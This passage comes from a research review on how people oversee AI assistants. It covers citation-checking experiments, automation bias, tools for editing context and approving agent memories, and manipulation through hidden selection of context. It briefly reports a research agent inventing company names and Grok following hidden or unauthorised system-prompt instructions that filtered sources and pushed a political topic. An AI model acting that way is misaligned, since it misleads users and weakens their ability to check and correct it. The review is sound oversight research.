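Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one, but the group checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). The per-answer rate is the better guide to how often a reader might catch a mistake, though it is still too high because a check only required seeing a source's address, not reading the page. Some checks may also have been accidental. Among people who saw five citation numbers, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, and it is easier to move the mouse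 over a number by accident when there are five.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine assistants. They told the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, but didn't mention the references. The students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time with every assistant. They used ChatGPT's references most, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. They were still satisfied with the assistants, mostly rating them above 4 out of 5.

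People differ widely in how often they click on sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people four answers with sources and four without. Participants clicked a source for 25.8% of the answers that had them, but 189 people never clicked and 45 clicked every time. The setting also matters, as the rate was 63.8% when the researchers had 16 other people use ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud.

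Not checking sources can be sensible. In the larger experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day would need about 20 extra minutes to check every answer. If the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, they would spend those 20 minutes catching one mistake. That is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for film trivia. For questions in between, readers have to decide which answers to check before they know which are wrong, and a plain list of links doesn't help them decide.

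### What links do to trust

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the extra four made almost no difference. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points.

ChatGPT hadn't used any of these pages, yet they made people trust its answers more. The researchers' software searched Google for pages that matched each answer after ChatGPT had written it, then attached the top results.

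Some participants instead saw random citations, which the software had found for other people's questions. Their answers scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid citations, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They don't report a direct test of that gain. Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, though the difference was not statistically significant. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are.

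People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or low trust led them to check. Finding a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 adults in the United States and published their analysis plan in advance. Participants rated nine answers from Google's AI summaries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The 785 people who saw links rated their trust 0.09 points higher on a seven-point scale than the 814 who saw the same text without links. That is about 1.5% of the scale's range. In separate analyses of the nine subjects, the increase was statistically significant for only three.

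They also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in three of the answers each person saw. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these answers, which could easily be chance. The margin of error is also consistent with a drop of about 0.05, roughly half of the increase from adding links.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. But each answer had just one bad link among working ones, and participants could discover it only by clicking it. People who saw links made about a third of a click more per page than those who didn't, so most of them probably never opened the bad link. The experiment therefore shows that people don't notice a bad link, not that they trust an answer after finding one. A provider that includes a bad link among good ones may lose little of its users' trust.

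### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, someone might miss a scheduling conflict by telling the team that the meeting is on Thursday after the assistant found no objections, when someone had objected.

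Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, produced the first kind in an experiment with 90 people. Participants chose delivery vehicles by comparing cargo space with length, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the group with the AI tool took about half as long. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, and 93% of choices were correct with the search engine but only 47% with the AI tool. Nobody who received a wrong answer from the tool went back to check a particular car or measurement. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

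A survey of those users would not have shown that half of them had just made a mistake. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with ratings. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as choosing the car that the tool recommends. *Accuracy* is whether the person's final answer is right. Human oversight needs *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. A display that raises trust in every answer makes this harder, and one that lowers trust in every answer may only make people reject good answers along with bad ones.

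### Sources beside right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured all of this in one experiment. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system that got half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| The AI's answer came with | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
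|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people follow it more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, so their reliance was more appropriate. But sources also made people more confident when the AI was wrong, and more than two-thirds of those people still gave the wrong answer.

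Accuracy was low when people were shown wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible to begin with.

Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the rows for "explanation" and "both" are closest to ordinary use. Adding sources to an explanation raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points when the AI was wrong and 1.7 points when it was right. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would give about two more correct answers per 100 overall if they behaved as they did in this experiment.

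When an assistant already shows sources, adding an explanation raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points if the assistant is right and lowers it by 8.7 points if it is wrong. These effects cancel out when the assistant is right about 57% of the time. Most assistants are right more often than that on most questions, so hiding their explanations would probably make people less accurate overall.

When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference may arise because more careful people clicked more. The sources were unusually good, since they were real and relevant, and the researchers found that they tended to be accurate. Many people could have found the right answer by reading them, but most who clicked a source beside a wrong answer still answered incorrectly.

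Sometimes people could find the mistake without a source. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference could be partly due to something else about those three questions.

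### Marking the doubtful parts

A display can also highlight the parts of an answer that may need checking. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the measurements in the AI tool's answers. They used an older model, GPT-3, because it provided the probability of each token. A measurement appeared in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, and another also saw the remaining measurements in green.

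On the comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% with both colours. The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask a follow-up question. Among people who first asked the tool to compare the two cars directly, 15 of 31 with coloured marks followed up, compared with 2 of 19 without. On an earlier comparison where the measurements were mostly right, only 5 of 24 people with marks followed up, so the colours helped them focus their effort on the answer that needed it. People's ratings of the tool's reliability hardly changed.

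The experiment made checking easier than it would normally be. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison, so anyone who asked again could get the right numbers. An ordinary model might repeat its mistake. The researchers also chose an error that the model was likely to be uncertain about, because this method colours a mistake green when the model is confident in it.

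Coloured marks had a less encouraging effect in an experiment by Li and Aral. They highlighted claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in some answers they also marked claims with valid references in green. The marks lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, even though some were green, and people spent about five seconds less on each page. These participants may have dismissed the answers instead of checking them as the car buyers did, but they only had to rate what they read, while the car buyers had to make a choice. The experiment didn't measure whether people could tell right claims from wrong ones, so it can't show whether their lower trust was an improvement.

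Law, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* by marking false claims. Ninety people whose work involves data analysis judged ten claims about visitors to an online shop, four of which were false. One group saw the analytic steps behind each claim, with the false claims and the conflicting figures in red. A second group saw the program code behind the claims, and a third saw no explanation. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), the average rating for false claims was −2.17 with the marked steps, 0.03 with the code and 1.63 with no explanation.

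These ratings show that people believe a red mark when it is always right. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so they could mark every false claim and no true ones. A real checker would miss some errors. The tested prototype shows claims that pass the check in blue, so a missed error would look as though the system had confirmed it.

Marking errors in red also led users to rate the chatbot as less reliable. Their average rating was 0.77, compared with 1.80 in the group that saw the same errors with code. A company that chose its design by user ratings would therefore choose the one that left errors harder to see.

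### Putting the evidence next to the claim

An assistant might report that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors in South Africa left after putting something in their cart but before checking out. A reader could wonder whether this means 31.3% of all those visitors or only of those who had filled a cart. In the system by Law and colleagues, holding the mouse over the number shows that it is the difference between the 67.3% of visitors who added an item and the 36% who reached the checkout. The reader can therefore tell, without opening another page or reading code, that the figure is a share of all the visitors.

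In a separate experiment with 90 people, every claim was true. The average accuracy rating was 2.55 with the steps, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with no explanation. Code raised belief almost as much as the steps did, even though more than half of the people who saw it were beginners or had no programming experience. Part of the increase may come from seeing any explanation, even one the reader can't follow. Neither experiment tested false claims with clear steps and no red marks, which would have shown whether people can find the mistakes themselves.

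Showing evidence beside a claim helps most when the original document is long. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use a model to extract the names of police officers who used force. The project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists often read whole documents to check a name. Keyword search made checking seven times faster, but it missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

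Lin and colleagues built BLIP, software that looks for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives the same answer. It then removes sentences until removing any other would change the answer. A journalist can read these sentences in place of a 35-page file. Asking a model to pick out its evidence was much less dependable. With three models, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

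But a passage can be enough to reproduce an answer even when the answer is wrong. If page 4 names an officer and page 30 corrects the name, BLIP could return only the sentence on page 4, because that sentence is enough for the model to repeat the wrong name. A journalist can use a short extract to check whether the text supports the answer, but may still need the rest of the file to find evidence against it.

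*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that also covers omissions. The software splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence in a set of research papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no support and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. It can do this because it has the whole set of papers in advance.

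Twenty-six NASA researchers did one task with PaperTrail and another with an ordinary display that let them click a sentence to see the original passage behind it. In each task, they had to check and improve about 300 words of AI-written text on Mars missions. Their average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary display. Yet they kept about as much of the AI's text with either display (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, on a scale where 1 means no changes). They also found PaperTrail harder to use, and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop.

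Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. But their measure of reliance counts changed words, which doesn't show whether the changes were needed. A researcher who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would get the same score as one who checked none. One participant reported making no edits after asking the AI several questions to verify its answers. The study had only 26 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change in behaviour. It shows that the display made people more wary, but not whether their final texts were more accurate.

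### Time and knowledge

More than half of the participants in the PaperTrail study mentioned lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes for each task, and the software was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants had little time to act on their doubts, since rewriting a summary of four technical papers takes much longer than asking a tool again for a car's cargo space. Time pressure probably explains much of the difference from the car experiment, although none of these studies varied how much time people had.

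The effect of readers' knowledge is harder to assess. The NASA researchers were experts, but the study excluded anyone who already knew the four papers well. One participant thought people would have needed to read the papers first, or bring papers they knew, to produce better results. A display can show readers the right passage, but they may not know enough to recognize that it describes a different kind of mission.

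Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. This suggests that the people most reassured by links may not be the best able to judge them, although education is only a rough measure of what people know about gun control or vaccines.

Together, the experiments suggest that a display helps most when it points to a specific doubtful claim that the reader can check quickly. The coloured measurements did this, because a reader needed only one more query to check them. With a list of ten links under a long answer, the reader has to find both the doubtful claim and the passage that would settle it.

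### From the laboratory to daily use

The participants in these experiments mostly had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Someone choosing a medical treatment might check much more carefully than a person paid a few dollars to answer trivia. But the experiments asked people to judge accuracy or rate their trust after every answer, which reminded them that the answer could be wrong. Most assistants don't ask this, so people who are busy with something else may check less than the participants did. The difference between 25.8% and 63.8% in the two studies by Kim and colleagues shows how much the setting can change the result.

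The AI also made errors much more often in these experiments than it usually does in daily use. It was wrong half the time in one experiment and on four of ten claims in another. People who go weeks without seeing a mistake may stop looking, so a display that works in a 15-minute session could lose its effect. Or they might learn which kinds of answers need checking, and get better at it than any newcomer. Single sessions can't show which happens. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can test such designs on their real users, and think they are unlikely to publish the results.

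Several of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but people's checking habits may not have changed as quickly. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, so older experiments could overstate how often readers would catch them.

None of these experiments tested an assistant that goes through a person's mailbox and can act on what it finds. With such an assistant, checking accurate citations could even make a user more confident in an answer that an unread email contradicts.

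## What happens when people can choose and edit the context?

A user who notices an outdated fact in a chatbot conversation usually corrects it in another message, so the model receives both the mistake and the correction. Researchers have built tools that let people remove the mistake, switch off old messages, or approve each memory before an agent uses it. People like these tools, and in a 132-person experiment, those who used one of them also got better work from the agent. But being able to edit the context did little to help people understand it unless the system also pointed out what to look at.

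### Rewriting the conversation

Most chatbots already allow some editing. Barry and Hines (2026) report in *Mutable Transcripts* that Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier message, but each edit starts a separate branch of the conversation. In Barry and Hines's prototype, the user instead types an instruction such as "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland." A model then rewrites the whole conversation, including the chatbot's earlier answers, as if the user had asked about Iceland from the start.

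Seventeen people, most of them researchers or software professionals, did three short tasks with and without this feature. They rated the editable version better on all five questions, including those about ease of use and confidence that the chatbot would follow the changed instructions. In three sample conversations, editing cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238. On average, 71% of the tokens in the unedited versions were out of date.

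This is weak evidence that editing leads to better answers. The researchers told participants what to type and did not measure the quality of later responses. One of the five questions was whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which is almost guaranteed by design once an edit has deleted that information.

Rewriting also destroys the record of what happened, and several participants worried about losing useful material. Suppose an email assistant worked this way, and the user changed "Thursday" to "Friday" after it had answered. The assistant could rewrite its answer as "Nobody has objected to Friday", although it had only looked for objections to Thursday.

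*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes a system in which a developer can save a point in a conversation, explore an alternative without changing the original, and bring selected results back. In 30 programming scenarios, branching reduced the size of the context by 58.1% but improved the responses by only 2.5%, so most of the text it removed had apparently done little harm to the responses.

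### Switching messages on and off

In *Mixed-Initiative Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give users finer control with Contextify, a chat program that shows a map of the conversation beside the text. Each message is a point on the map. The user can edit a message, start a branch from it, or switch it off. A message that is switched off stays on the map, but the model no longer receives it.

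A branch includes the main conversation up to the point where the branch splits off, but none of the other branches. For each reply, the software collects the messages on the current path, removes any that the user has switched off, adds any that the user has switched on from elsewhere, and sorts the result by time. A separate model suggests when to start a branch, when to return to the main conversation, and when to save something for reuse, such as a template for answering interview questions. These suggestions take effect only if the user accepts them.

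Six people spent 15 minutes with Contextify and 15 with ChatGPT, designing products such as a device for keeping track of important objects. Three wanted to organise the context themselves. Two kept the main conversation tidy, and the third used branches to compare options. The other three preferred to leave the organising to the AI, which one of them called "more organized than me."

Even people who liked branches needed prompting to use them. The participant who compared options said, "without an agent like this, I often forget to branch." One participant who delegated started a new chat for short tasks instead.

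Participants said that seeing the context gave them a sense of control, often more than being able to change it did. One said, "I can tell which information is inside the context window and which is not." This was not quite true, because the software could add a summary of a completed branch to the system prompt, and Li and colleagues left these summaries out of the interface to keep it simple. A user could therefore believe the map was complete and miss text that affected the next answer.

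The study can't show whether Contextify improved the product designs, because nobody scored them. The participants also knew ChatGPT much better than Contextify, and ChatGPT did not provide comparable logs of how they organised their work. Li and colleagues use ChatGPT only as a reference point for describing behaviour. The participants split evenly between curating and delegating, but six people are too few to tell us much about how common each preference is.

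### Monitoring and control

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologists Nelson and Narens's theory of how people manage their own memories. In this theory, one level of the mind stores and retrieves information, and a second level makes judgements about it. *Monitoring* gives the second level information about what the first holds, and *control* carries the second level's decisions back to the first. Students are monitoring when they notice that they can't recall a formula, and exercising control when they then study it again. Control depends on monitoring, since a student who wrongly thinks they know the formula won't study it.

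With a programming agent, the developer and the agent share this loop. The developer decides what information the agent should remember, where it applies and when it is out of date, and the agent stores, selects and uses it. Developers who don't know what the agent has stored have no good basis for changing it.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and found that most were not effectively monitoring their agents' memory. Eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One opened the list Codex had saved and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had tried asking an agent to repeat what it remembered, which meant relying on the agent's own account. Ten usually checked memory only after something had gone wrong.

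MemoSync, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, lets the developer step in at four points:

1. Before the system saves or changes a memory, the developer approves it and decides whether it applies to the current session, the project or all of their work.
2. Before the agent starts on a request, the developer sees which memories it will receive and how it expects to use each one, and can add or remove some.
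3. While the agent works, it cites memories as it applies them, and the developer can stop it and correct it.
4. Afterwards, a separate check reports whether each memory shaped the work, had no visible effect or did not apply, or whether the agent violated it.

In the paper's example, an online shop has a rule that the code must store prices in whole cents, but the agent charges a test order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250. The final check flags the mistake and shows where it occurred. It can find such a violation even if the agent never mentions the rule, though a model makes the judgement. The developer can then make the rule compulsory for the next request.

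### Three ways to manage an agent's memory

The main experiment involved 132 people who had used AI programming tools. Each worked on two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, over four sessions totaling a little over two hours. Everyone used the same agent and model, but the agent had one of three kinds of memory, with 44 people assigned to each kind.

One group had MemoSync. A second had automatic memory, which saved information without asking. People in this group could see a summary and request changes in the chat, but could not edit individual entries. The third group had a text file that both they and the agent could edit, and the agent received the whole file with every request.

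After each session, participants saw the stored items and rated how closely each one matched what they had wanted stored. They also rated how completely they thought the agent remembered it and how far they thought the agent had applied it.

| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Editable file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored and wanted content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy of people's beliefs about stored content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
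| Error in judging how far the agent applied an item (1–5 scale) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Monitoring actions, such as opening a memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions, such as approving or editing one | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

MemoSync's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant in the first four rows. Its users each performed about 96 monitoring and control actions, or roughly one every 80 seconds. Yet Zhang and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in perceived workload or time on task. Another test ruled out a medium-sized difference in workload, but a smaller one remains possible.

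They suggest that the work felt light because MemoSync presented each item when it mattered. The other two groups had to decide for themselves when to look.

### Why permission to edit was not enough

The people with a text file had the most direct control over what the agent received, because they could read and change any line. But they knew the file's contents least well, and the contents matched their wishes least.

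They also rarely used their power to edit. The ratio between the groups implies about one control action for every four people with a file over the whole experiment. Some people may have asked the agent to edit the file for them, and this count may not include those edits. The file grew as people and the agent added to it, and the developers in the interviews said they rarely read such files in full once the files became long.

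Permission to edit therefore did not amount to oversight. To correct a bad line, a person has to know it is there, recognise that it is wrong and reach it before the agent acts on it. An editable file helps only with the correction itself.

One of the measures behind this finding has a serious weakness. The agent had stored every item in the questionnaire in full, so the right answer about an item's content was always 5 out of 5. Someone who trusted the agent blindly would have scored 100%, so the 93.6% for MemoSync may partly reflect confidence. The questionnaire also covered only stored items, so it could not show whether people believed the agent had saved rules that it hadn't.

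The other results still support the finding. People with a file were worse than MemoSync users at identifying whether an item applied to a session, a project or all their work, and a habit of giving the top rating would not have helped on that task. They were no better than people with automatic memory at judging how far the agent had applied each item, even though they could read and edit everything.

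Their task scores were still significantly higher than those of people with automatic memory. Zhang and colleagues think the file preserved useful details, such as how to fix a particular error, while the automatic system condensed its memories and kept at most 50. A context can help an agent do good work even when the person responsible for it has lost track of what it contains. That may satisfy a developer who only wants working code, but losing track makes it harder for them to notice when an old rule starts causing trouble.

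### What made MemoSync users' results better?

The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of people's decisions from that of MemoSync's other features. MemoSync makes extra model calls to propose memories, find conflicts and check finished work. These steps might have improved the code even if nobody had learned anything about the agent's memory. Testing a version of MemoSync that ran the same checks but asked for no approvals would help separate the two effects.

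The timing of the advantage also complicates the explanation, because MemoSync users already scored higher in the first session, when there was no earlier session to remember. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, the system could still have picked out useful requirements as soon as people typed them, but that is a benefit of organising the current task more than of managing long-term memory.

The researchers had also run the agent by itself, without accumulated memory, to see how hard the tasks were. It scored about 50%, close to the results of the automatic and file groups. This comparison is rough because participants had to describe the tasks in their own words, but it gives little sign that memory improved the agent's work in those two groups.

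MemoSync's advantage over automatic memory is less certain when the measure includes *scope* (where a memory should apply) as well as content. On this combined measure, MemoSync scored a match of 69.0%, compared with 50.0% for the editable file, but its lead over automatic memory was not statistically significant. The two applications were similar, so carrying everything from one to the other probably caused few conflicts. Automatic memory might do worse if the second project used a different database or followed different rules.

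Zhang and colleagues also ran an exploratory *mediation analysis*, which tests whether differences in one measure can statistically account for differences in another. The analysis suggested that MemoSync improved the match between stored and wanted memories mainly by improving people's knowledge of what the agent had stored. In the comparison with automatic memory, plausible effects ranged from 0.01 to 21.5 percentage points, barely excluding zero. Participants also rated the same items on both measures at the same time, so a generally satisfied participant could have rated both highly without one causing the other.

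A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the finished applications and judged whether the agent had applied each memory. It agreed with human researchers on 97.5% of a sample of 200 memory judgements. This supports the memory results, but the check did not cover the application scores.

### A week of real work

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Later in their work, six let the agent run for longer stretches and spent a smaller share of their activity on monitoring and control. One said they "gradually felt confident enough to delegate complex tasks to it."

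Some also used the records to catch mistakes without watching the agent constantly. One left the agent working while they wrote a paper, and came back to find that MemoSync had flagged a memory the agent had not followed. That person said they would have missed this with their previous tools. Another stopped the agent as soon as it cited the wrong memory.

The trial does not show whether it was safe for developers to delegate more. They could safely watch less if the system was reliably catching errors, but the trial had no comparison group and did not measure the errors that developers missed. Developers who were tired of checking could have produced the same pattern.

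Several of the nine wanted fewer confirmations. Two thought the agent should go ahead when an instruction was simple, and another wanted it to save a clearly stated naming preference without asking. In their research on system prompts, Neumann and colleagues similarly found that people preferred making choices in a dedicated settings area to being interrupted during a task.

### Steering a research agent while it works

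Research agents can search for many minutes before they produce a report, and a user who wants something different may have to wait until the end and start again. In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that the user can stop at any time. The user can see each search, page and note, quote one back to the agent, and give the agent new directions. When the user selects a claim, the system searches earlier steps for the evidence behind it.

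The paper describes a recruiter using an agent to find the founders of companies in a start-up programme. The recruiter sees that the agent is searching at random, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later, a series of missing web pages leads the recruiter to discover that the agent has invented some company names. The recruiter quotes the original list and tells the agent to follow it. The researchers wrote this example as a demonstration, but it shows the value of correcting an agent early, since the recruiter intervenes before the invented companies can distort the final report.

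Fifteen frequent users of research agents rated the system an average of 4.40 out of 5 for steering and 4.80 for making the process visible. They had no other system to compare it with during the study. The researchers did not measure whether steering made the reports more accurate. The system did well on two standard tests of research agents, but it ran without human help in both.

One participant said they could be "quite confident" that the final report was truthful because they had gradually built trust in the agent. That trust may have been justified, but a report can contain errors even if its reader took part in the research. Other participants wanted more control over the context itself. One asked to delete earlier material and another to edit it, since a new instruction redirects the agent but leaves the material that misled it in the context.

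### When steering did not improve judgement

A larger experiment had less encouraging results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent for everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

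Involving people helped repair poor plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. Three of the six original plans were already correct, so editing them could improve little and could easily introduce mistakes.

In the study by He and colleagues, people also said whether they trusted the plan and how the agent carried it out. Their trust counted as well calibrated if they trusted correct work and distrusted flawed work. The researchers had expected involvement to improve calibration, but neither editing the plan nor supervising the actions did. The researchers think the plans looked plausible enough to mislead people. Involvement also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

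MemoSync users reported no such increase in workload, possibly because they reviewed individual memories with a stated use, while plan editor users had to review a whole plan in an unfamiliar format. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The plans came from GPT-3.5, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. Fewer mistakes would reduce the benefit of checking every plan, but plausible mistakes would be no easier to notice.

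### The risk of just clicking "accept"

One participant in the Contextify study worried that an overly active assistant would reduce users to clicking "accept", leaving them with an "empty head." The interface made this more likely by offering only two responses to a suggestion. Another participant wanted a third, which was to put the suggestion in a separate branch and decide later.

People may also examine a system's choices once and then stop. The eight experts who tried Attune, the scoring tool by Chopra and colleagues, generally inspected its criteria at the start, rarely went back to them, and spent most of their later effort adjusting scores and rules. This is efficient if the criteria are right, but an error missed at the start can affect every later score.

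Counting approvals doesn't show how carefully people made them. MemoSync logs an approval as a control action whether the developer thought about it for a minute or clicked at once, so the average of 25.3 could include many reflexive clicks. The number is also high partly because MemoSync prompts developers for approval and the other two systems don't.

A proposal also directs people's attention towards some items and away from others. MemoSync users can open the full store and add a memory that the system did not select, but they need a reason to look for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can enter people's decisions this way. They recommend showing what the system left out and why. They also recommend recording whether the agent or the developer made each decision, which would help establish who is responsible for it.

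Researchers could test for careless approval by planting a harmful suggestion among good ones and counting how many people accept it. The studies of Contextify, MemoSync and InterDeepResearch did not do this. The plan experiment came closest, because He and colleagues knew which plans were flawed. In that experiment, the chance to intervene did not make people better at telling good plans from bad.

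### When is managing the context worth the effort?

Delegation makes most sense when a task is short, the system is usually right, or the user has no special knowledge to add. Suppose that reviewing a plan gains two points on average when the plan is flawed and loses one when it is correct, because people sometimes spoil a good plan. By the same reasoning as Horvitz's thresholds, reviewing is worthwhile only if more than a third of the plans are flawed. If 5% are flawed, 100 reviews gain 10 points and lose 95, before counting the time spent reviewing.

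Half of the plans in the experiment by He and colleagues were flawed, which favoured human involvement. As agents improve, asking people to review every plan becomes harder to justify.

But some of the information that people contribute doesn't depend on the agent's ability. Even with a better model, the context has to include the fact that a user has changed their mind about Thursday, or that a rule for one client should not apply to another. Automatic memory required the least effort from people in the MemoSync experiment, and it produced the lowest task scores. The Contextify users who delegated still wanted some involvement. One expected the system to return the broad structure for human review, and another wanted to set the goals at the start and step in when reviewing the work.

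The case for control also depends on the user's skill. The MemoSync participants had experience with programming tools, and a developer can recognise a wrong rule about prices. Someone researching an unfamiliar illness may not know which of 25 medical papers to keep in the context, and could easily remove the one that matters because it is hard to read.

Even people who know little about the subject know what instructions they gave, so they can check a short list of those still in effect. Managing the context is most likely to be worth the effort when the system narrows it to a few items like these, which the user understands better than the system does. The user would still need a way to see what the list leaves out, since the system could have omitted an important instruction.

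## How can control over context be used to manipulate people?

Software can leave information out of a context window by accident, as when a summary drops a user's instruction, but a company can also do this on purpose. *Manipulation through selection* means steering a person by choosing what information reaches them or their assistant while hiding the rule behind the choice, even if all of that information is true.

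The user also wasn't told that the email assistant read only the 25 newest messages, but this was a defect rather than manipulation, because nobody chose that limit to make the user believe something. A cinema poster that quotes only favorable reviews isn't quite manipulation either, because everyone knows that posters leave out the bad ones.

### Three good reviews

Suppose a product is either good or bad, with equal odds. Each review is positive 70% of the time if the product is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. A reader sees three reviews, all positive. If they take these as a fair sample, the probability that the product is good is

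0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.4³) = 0.343 / 0.407 ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose the system has ten reviews and shows three positive ones whenever it can find them. A good product has at least three positive reviews out of ten 99.8% of the time, but a bad product manages it 83.3% of the time. For a reader who knows the rule, the probability is only

0.998 / (0.998 + 0.833) ≈ 0.55.

That is barely above the 50% the reader started with. If the system had 100 reviews to pick from, almost every bad product would have three positive ones, so the reader should stay at 50%.

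The gap is widest when exactly three of the ten reviews are positive. A reader who saw all ten would put the chance of a good product at about 4%, while the trusting reader who saw only the three positive ones would put it at 84%, even though nobody told them anything false.

An AI model may treat the reviews it is given as complete. If the software gives it only three favorable reviews out of ten, nothing in the context window shows that the other seven exist. The user might have been suspicious of a page of pure praise but gets a reasoned recommendation instead. It may include links to the three real reviews, and links tend to make people trust an answer more.

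In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom identified conditions under which hiding bad news fails. Suppose buyers know that a seller has ten reviews and could show them all. They can assume that any hidden review is negative, so a seller who shows three positive reviews leaves them only 4% confident in the product. A seller with seven positive reviews does better to show all seven, which makes buyers 86% confident even if they assume the other three are negative. Sellers with good news keep revealing it until buyers can infer what the remaining sellers are hiding. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

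This protects buyers only if they know how much the seller could have shown and are suspicious enough to draw the conclusion. Users of an assistant usually don't know whether a search found ten reviews or ten thousand, or whether anyone stood to gain from the ranking.

### What xAI's employees changed

A provider can hide a rule in the system prompt about which sources a chatbot may use. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without asking anyone, and said xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

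This closely resembles the review example. Someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation could have received accurate statements from real sources, and nothing in the answer would have shown that an instruction had ruled out other sources.

On May 14, 2025, another change to the prompt had a much more visible effect. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said an unauthorised modification "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic." Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photo from a dog show and got a reply on the same subject. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), Grok was echoing views Musk had shared on X.

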